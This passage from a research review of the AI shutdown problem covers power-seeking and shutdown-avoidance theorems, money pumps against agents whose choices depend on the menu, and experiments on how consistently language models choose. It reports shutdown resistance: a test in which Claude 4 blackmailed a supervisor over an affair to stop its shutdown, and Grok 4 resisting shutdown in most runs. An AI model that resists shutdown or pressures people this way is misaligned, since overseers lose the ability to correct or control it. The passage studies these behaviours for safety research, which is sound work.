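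Turner and Tadepalli do discuss training. Here the parameter is the reward function used in training, and the decision function gives the probability that training produces an agent with a given behaviour. They illustrate this with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose a training method can explore the first room, which has a key, and three further rooms, one of which has a sword. If the key earns more reward than the sword, the trained agent may stay in the first room, but if the rewards are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. A method that explores too little to find a way out of the first room, such as the early deep-learning method DQN, produces an agent that stays there under any such reward function. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train agents for many different tasks.

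The same game shows why it matters what the parameter assigns values to. At the start, the agent has five actions. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the parameter assigns values to actions, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down, so the agent dies under most settings. If the parameter assigns values to later outcomes, most settings lead the agent to climb down and survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but less useful in practice. They also say their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

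Turner later became more critical of the earlier work on optimal agents. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about that work, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He argues that rewards change a network during training but need not become the goal that the trained network pursues. He says the paper with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically, and a footnote in that paper already makes the point about rewards. His criticism therefore applies less to the retargetability theorem than to its predecessor, but it weakens any inference from reward functions to the behaviour of trained agents.

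### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the theorem to an agent that has learned a goal. Unlike the second-best chooser, this agent follows the best policy for the reward function it has learned, so a single ranking represents its choices. That reward function may differ from the one the engineers used.

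Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit its behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end. They assume that training is equally likely to select any goal in the set.

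The agent then enters a new state from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others let it continue. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the states ahead, so swapping those rewards still gives a training-compatible goal.

The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once. Suppose it could reach the other state in one step and stay there, and that each step's reward counts 90 per cent as much as the one before. Staying there is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the state's reward. If the reward is 8 for shutdown and 0.5 for the other state, the agent prefers shutdown, by 8 to 5. After the swap, it prefers to continue, by 80 to 0.5.

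If n such states are available, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is 90 per cent. The more the agent values later rewards, the more states can qualify.

The result also requires non-negative rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth −2 and the other state −1. Staying in the other state gives a total of −10, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, staying gives −20 and shutdown −1, so the agent still shuts down. The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore depends partly on assuming that existing is never worse than not existing.

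This result doesn't extend directly to agents without a preference relation. The retargetability theorem allows other decision rules, but Krakovna and Kramar's proof that the swap redirects the agent assumes that the agent chooses an optimal policy. Without that assumption, the swap may not redirect the agent. The second-best chooser, for example, shut down in half of the cases once it had to choose in two stages.

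#### Are all these goals equally likely?

Thorstad rejects the assumption that every goal compatible with an agent's training is equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably walk away, however many bad options there are. If every goal that fitted past experience were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall as the number of other options grew. Thorstad argues that current AI systems learn features such as theft and danger, which guide them in new situations. An agent could likewise learn from familiar cases that it should honour shutdown requests.

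His objection is strong because the numbers depend heavily on this assumption. If each goal that favours shutdown has nine swapped versions that avoid it, and there are no other goals, the chance of avoiding shutdown is 90 per cent when all the goals are equally likely. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown 81 times as likely as each of its swapped versions, the chance falls to 9/(9 + 81), or 10 per cent.

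CoinRun supports Thorstad on this point. Training didn't determine the rewards of unseen states, yet the agent reliably ran to the end of the level rather than behaving as if its goal had been chosen at random. But its designers wanted something else, so the example is also a reason not to assume that an agent will generalise correctly from what it learns about shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw, and the agent learning a goal at all, among their simplifying assumptions. They call for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold. *The Veto Variable* (2026) comments that their result replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training. It considers it an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

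### Other recent work

Most proposals for agents that accept shutdown still start from utilities or preferences, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* does. Hudson also works on the agent's goal, but he cites *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which tries to define a corrigible policy instead of a corrigible reward function.

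One result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows that a policy can keep an agent responsive to human intervention without benefiting people overall, and that another can benefit people without keeping the agent responsive. Whether a policy has either property depends on the actions it leads the agent to take and their consequences, not on whether a preference relation represents the agent's choices. The paper's main theorem, however, relies on its ranked utility functions.

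Experiments need no preference axioms because they only record what a system does. Thorstad describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This result shows what the model did when blackmail was possible. To find out whether its treatment of shutdown depends on the available options, researchers would have to repeat the test with the same planned shutdown but different ways of responding to it.

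## Whether exploitation and training remove menu-dependence

An agent that chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} might not keep choosing that way. A trader could profit from the inconsistency until the agent or its owner corrected it. Training might also remove the inconsistency before anyone used the agent.

### A money pump for a failure of alpha

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with and less money. The standard example is an agent whose pairwise choices form a cycle. An agent that violates alpha can also be money-pumped, even if its pairwise choices are transitive.

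Suppose the agent holds y, and a trader charges one cent for every swap.

1. The trader offers x in exchange for y. The agent pays a cent and takes x.
2. The trader now puts z on offer as well, and offers to exchange x for either y or z. The agent pays a cent and takes y.
3. The trader withdraws z and starts again.

Each round costs the agent two cents and leaves it holding y again. The agent never takes z, so the trader never has to give it up.

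This exploitation works only if the trader controls the menu. If z were always available, the agent would settle on y and stop paying, and if z were never available, it would settle on x.

Exploitation also requires that the fee not change the agent's choices. In step 1 the agent compares y with x minus a cent, which isn't exactly the menu {x, y}. Tyson's satisficer, for example, sometimes takes its second-best option when a bad option lowers its threshold to 2. The second-best option scores exactly 2, so if the threshold stays there, even a tiny fee puts that option below it, and the agent keeps what it has.

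Exploitation also requires the swaps to be reversible, and an agent that has prevented its button from being pressed can't pay another cent to undo that. But a single change of menu can make the agent that takes the middle option prevent a press, and its operators then lose control of it.

The payments are a mistake only if x and y are the same options whether or not z is available. Someone who pays to move into the shade when the sun comes out, and pays to move back when it clouds over, ends up where they started with less money, but they got the seat they wanted each time. Likewise, an agent that cares whether z is available gets what it wants with each payment.

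### Looking ahead and sticking to a plan

An agent that looks ahead can avoid the pump without changing its choices from {x, y} and {x, y, z}. Suppose it holds y and knows that the trader will make the first two offers and then leave. It predicts that it would choose y at the second offer, so accepting the first would leave it with y and two cents less, and it does better to refuse. But a trader who conceals that z is coming still collects both fees, because the agent must expect the second offer to reason this way.

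An agent can also choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Its plans lead to four results:

- y, if it refuses to trade
- x, less one cent
- y, less two cents
- z, less two cents

The agent avoids a sure loss as long as it doesn't pick the third plan. It might pay a cent for x and then refuse the second offer. Its choices from the two smaller menus don't determine which plan it picks, because this menu contains a worse version of y, and that option may affect what an agent that fails alpha chooses. But the agent chooses from the plans only once, so the trader has no second menu to use against it.

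Both replies require that the agent never choose a plan when another would leave it with the same thing and more money. An agent can meet that condition and still violate alpha when all the prices are equal. Avoiding money pumps therefore doesn't require a preference relation.

Even if the agent, or whoever maintains it, removes the inconsistency, exploitation gives it no reason to settle on the safe choice. Always choosing x over y stops the losses, and so does always choosing y over x. Likewise, the agent that takes the middle option could become consistent by always leaving the button alone or by always preventing a press.

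Engineers could also decide that occasional losses are acceptable if the inconsistency makes the agent safer. Philosophers use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, and an agent built to be safe need not be rational. Accepting the losses works less well if the agent can notice them and can change its own decision rule or build a successor.

### Results for agents with gaps

Writers on the shutdown problem have discussed money pumps mainly as a threat to agents with preferential gaps. An agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them might swap A for B and later B for A−. This pump is non-forcing because the agent could have refused either trade. In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences compel it to accept every trade.

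Sami Petersen addresses both kinds in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He assumes that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. He first considers an agent that looks only at the present offer. It discards every option it ranks strictly below another, and then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen proves that nobody can force such an agent into a sure loss when it faces no uncertainty.

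To deal with non-forcing pumps, he adds a condition about the past. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In the example, A− was worse than A at the start, so an agent that has swapped A for B won't go on to take A−, and the agent ends up with either A or B.

Petersen proves that agents following this rule avoid dominated plans, which are strictly worse than another available plan. For an agent that makes a new plan at every step, the proof covers uncertainty as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For an agent that reasons backwards from the end, he drops that restriction.

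The rule makes the agent's choices look less consistent than its preferences are. The agent takes only B from {B, A−} if it has already given up A, but it may take either if A was never available. An observer who recorded only the current menu might think the agent had changed its mind.

#### Do the gaps close?

John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that gaps in an agent's preferences lead it to follow dominated strategies. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth also worries that a capable agent would come to act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley partly agrees. He says that an agent with gaps has to stick to a plan to avoid money pumps, and that it then behaves as if it were indifferent between A and B and preferred both to A−. He doesn't think this would make the agent resist shutdown.

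Thornley argues from how competent agents revise their beliefs. Suppose leaving the button alone might lead to a trajectory in which the agent gets 1 unit of utility and then shuts down, while blocking it might lead to one in which the agent gets 0 and then 2. For a past choice to have turned the gap between these trajectories into a preference, the agent must once have chosen between them as certainties. It would have given the other trajectory lengths zero probability at that point, and would later have to give them positive probability. Thornley expects competent agents not to revise their beliefs in this way.

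Petersen distinguishes the options that were acceptable at the start from the one the agent happens to take. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. For agents that don't know what options they will meet, he proves limits on how far gaps can close. If no new options appear, no gaps close. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far gaps can close, however many choices the agent makes.

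None of this covers an agent that fails alpha. Petersen's proofs start from a preference relation, and a single relation combining this agent's preferences from both menus would rank x strictly above y and y strictly above x, a cycle that Suzumura consistency excludes. Wentworth worries that gaps will fill up, but this agent may not have any gaps, since it makes a definite choice from each menu.

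### Regularity

Testing language models for failures of alpha requires a version of the condition for probabilities. A language model normally gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so if that is enough to make an option choosable, every option is choosable and alpha holds trivially.

Theorists often treat a condition called regularity as the counterpart of alpha. As Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, state it, adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely. In symbols, with p(x, A) for the probability of choosing x from A:

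if x is in A and A ⊆ B, then p(x, A) ≥ p(x, B)

Any agent that fails alpha also fails regularity, because it sometimes takes an option from a larger menu that it never takes from a smaller one. But an agent can fail regularity without failing alpha. For example, an agent with gaps that picks evenly among a short run and two equally good long runs takes the short run a third of the time. If a better long run becomes available, the agent stops taking the other two and takes the short run half the time. The short run has become more likely, which violates regularity, but a preference relation still represents which runs are choosable.

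Caliari and Petri study agents that first narrow the menu and then pick at random from what remains, with probability proportional to each option's fixed weight. They prove that regularity holds for every set of weights exactly when the first step satisfies both alpha and beta. Agents with gaps fail beta, so they violate regularity for some sets of weights.

The pattern that Cullen and colleagues train for avoids this problem. An agent that splits its choices evenly between the available lengths, then takes the best run of the chosen length, chooses the short run half the time on both menus. More generally, adding a new length lowers the chance of every existing run, and adding a run of an existing length can lower only the chances of other runs of that length. The agent therefore satisfies regularity, even though it has gaps.

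Most experiments test a condition stricter than regularity, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. If a model chooses A over B by 60 per cent to 40, and a third option takes 10 percentage points from B, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 2. That violates independence, but neither A nor B has become more likely, so regularity holds.

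Pooled data can also mislead. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with two people:

| | Takes x from {x, y} | Takes x from {x, y, z} | Favourite on both menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20 per cent | 30 per cent | y |
| Second person | 70 per cent | 80 per cent | x |
| Average | 45 per cent | 55 per cent | None |

When their choices are pooled, the two people seem to switch from y to x when z is added, although neither person's favourite has changed. The paper also attributes the violation of regularity to pooling, but averaging the same people can't create a rise that none of them shows, and here both already take x more often from the larger menu.

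### Experiments that add an option

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models for effects that psychologists know from people. The models showed the attraction effect, where a decoy makes a similar option more popular, as Fumble did for Resist, and the compromise effect, where an option gains from lying between two extremes. They also showed two other effects of the available options. The pattern of effects differed somewhat from the human one.

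Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how much the odds move. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk, and to answer with a single letter. Then they added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on both counts. They scored each model from 0 to 1. If the odds between the first two portfolios don't change, the score is 1, and if they change by a factor of three, it is 0.5. Other tests checked whether a model treated two identical portfolios alike and whether its choices from pairs were transitive. Some of the average scores were:

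| Model | Identical portfolios | Worse third portfolio | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.968 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.986 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |

The worse third portfolio changed the odds in every model. If the change were the same on every menu, Gemma 4's score would mean a change by a factor of about 15. Testing only on pairs would make these models look highly consistent, since eleven of the twelve scored at least 0.957 for transitivity and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

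Buchanan and Foster suggest that a bias towards particular positions in the list explains much of this, since a model that treats identical portfolios unequally may also be sensitive to a longer list. Their scores only weakly support this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an extreme position bias but fairly stable odds, while Gemma 2 had little position bias but unstable odds.

They conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't, so changing the menu reverses a choice only when two options are nearly tied. If so, a money pump would earn little, because a nearly indifferent model should pay only a small fee to swap. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for models that reason before they choose.

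#### A larger test with controls for noise

The most careful measurement comes from a different kind of system. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and gives a probability to each option on a list. Its tasks included sorting bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted. Rajput and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and called the model 299,463 times. For each message, they first gave it two options, the right label and the most tempting wrong one, and then added a third.

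Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so each menu was run twice and the random variation subtracted. On the two main sets of messages, adding a third label typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, changed them by a factor of more than 1.2. With 255 options, the typical change was a factor of 2.2 to 2.8, depending on what the extra options were.

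The changes had a direction. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it, and so helped the right answer. Attraction would have had the opposite effect. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed the average probabilities as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.656 | 0.640 |
| Wrong answer | 0.344 | 0.236 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | – | 0.124 |

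On average, neither original option gained, as regularity requires, though an average can hide gains on individual messages.

For alpha, the more informative figure is how often the most likely label changes. On one set of bank messages, it changed in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when the third label was unrelated, random or merely similar, and in 15 per cent when it was a paraphrase. These figures overstate how often alpha fails, because some changes will be chance and others may be cases where the new label itself came top, which alpha allows. The paraphrase scored higher than the original wording in a quarter of cases.

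*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that as the number of options grows, language models increasingly choose those near the top of the list, regardless of where the right answer is. Reversing the options' numbers made no difference, so the bias comes from position in the list. An experiment that adds an option therefore has to vary the order too, as Rajput and colleagues did in their tests of a third label.

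#### Inconsistency in choices from pairs

Other studies find inconsistency without changing the size of the menu. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks i over j 70 per cent of the time and j over k 80 per cent of the time should pick i over k at least 80 per cent of the time. The paper finds significant violations in every model and dataset it tests, and rules out random noise around a single ranking as the explanation. This is compatible with Buchanan and Foster's high scores for transitivity, because a model that picked i over k 75 per cent of the time in this example would violate the strong condition but still favour i over j, j over k and i over k.

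One possible explanation is that the model has several rankings and draws one at random each time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets out a test of this idea for seven moral principles. A model that chose this way would never violate regularity, because if a ranking puts an option first in a large menu, it also puts that option first in any smaller part of the menu that contains it. The model's majority choices could still form a cycle. With three equally likely rankings, xyz, yzx and zxy, it picks x over y, y over z and z over x two times in three. Inconsistent choices from pairs therefore don't show that regularity fails.

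A model can rank two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. A forum post, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, describes 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models tended to choose an 80 per cent chance of a $300 job over a 20 per cent chance of a $1,400 job, but put a higher price on the second. If a model priced them at $220 and $260, a trader could sell it the riskier chance for $260, swap that for the safer one, and buy the safer one back for $220. The model would lose $40 even though the trader never added or removed an option.

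### What training rewards

An ordinary reward function scores what the agent does, regardless of what else it could have done. A policy that earned the highest possible reward on every menu would therefore satisfy alpha. But training only corrects choices on the menus it includes.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one more cautious, and the model's choices on such menus closely matched the targets. The training specified target odds for pairs of portfolios, which leaves open what the model does when a third portfolio is added.

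Developers often train language models on human comparisons with a method that gives each answer a single score. If a model's choices followed such scores, apart from random noise, they would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports violations of this condition, which suggests that current training leaves some inconsistency.

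Selecting for accuracy may even favour menu-dependence. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, so that the other labels couldn't affect its score. This made the odds almost perfectly stable, but the highest-scoring label was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's usual choice. With 128 options, it was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the usual choice. Part of the loss may come from the change of question, since "does this label fit?" is not the same as "which label fits best?". Still, engineers who cared only about accuracy would have kept the version whose odds depend on the menu.

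They also ran two small models themselves. One scored each option separately, and a third label changed its odds by no more than about 3 per cent. The other read the whole list in its prompt, and its odds typically changed by a factor of two to three. So engineers can largely remove this kind of dependence through a system's design, without relying on training. An agent that always took the option with the highest separate score would have a complete and transitive ranking, which the Second and Third Theorems also require.

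Training for POST works in the opposite direction, because it rewards an agent for not settling on one length. Thorstad's coin-collecting example illustrates how it can preserve a lack of preference that an ordinary reward would remove. But a preference relation with gaps can represent the resulting choices, so they aren't evidence that a failure of alpha would survive training. A more direct test would be to train an agent on pairs of lengths, then add a clumsy version of one of the runs as a third option.

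### Wording and menus in shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team both varied the instructions in their shutdown tests. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when Schlatter and colleagues told it to allow shutdown even if that interfered with its task. In the DeepMind team's tests, resistance disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

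As Thorstad describes them, neither study compared runs that differed only in the options available to the model, so they give no evidence on whether a model's treatment of shutdown depends on the menu.

The DeepMind team came closest when it told the models that they could comply by continuing to the next problem. This may in effect have added an option for any model that had not already factored it in. It may also just have made the request clearer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

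A test of menu-dependence would have to separate the effect of an added option from the effect of its wording, because adding an option normally means adding words. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that cues in the wording substantially change how often twelve models choose an option. Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to these cues, and step-by-step reasoning can make a model more sensitive.

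Researchers could control for this by describing the extra option in every run and saying in half of them that it is unavailable. They could give a model one effective way to resist shutdown, one way to allow it, and, as the extra option, a clumsy way to resist. If the model chose the effective method in 20 per cent of runs when the clumsy one was unavailable and in 30 per cent when it was available, and the difference was larger than chance would explain, the model would violate regularity in the way that matters for safety. Varying the order of the options would rule out a bias towards the top of the list.
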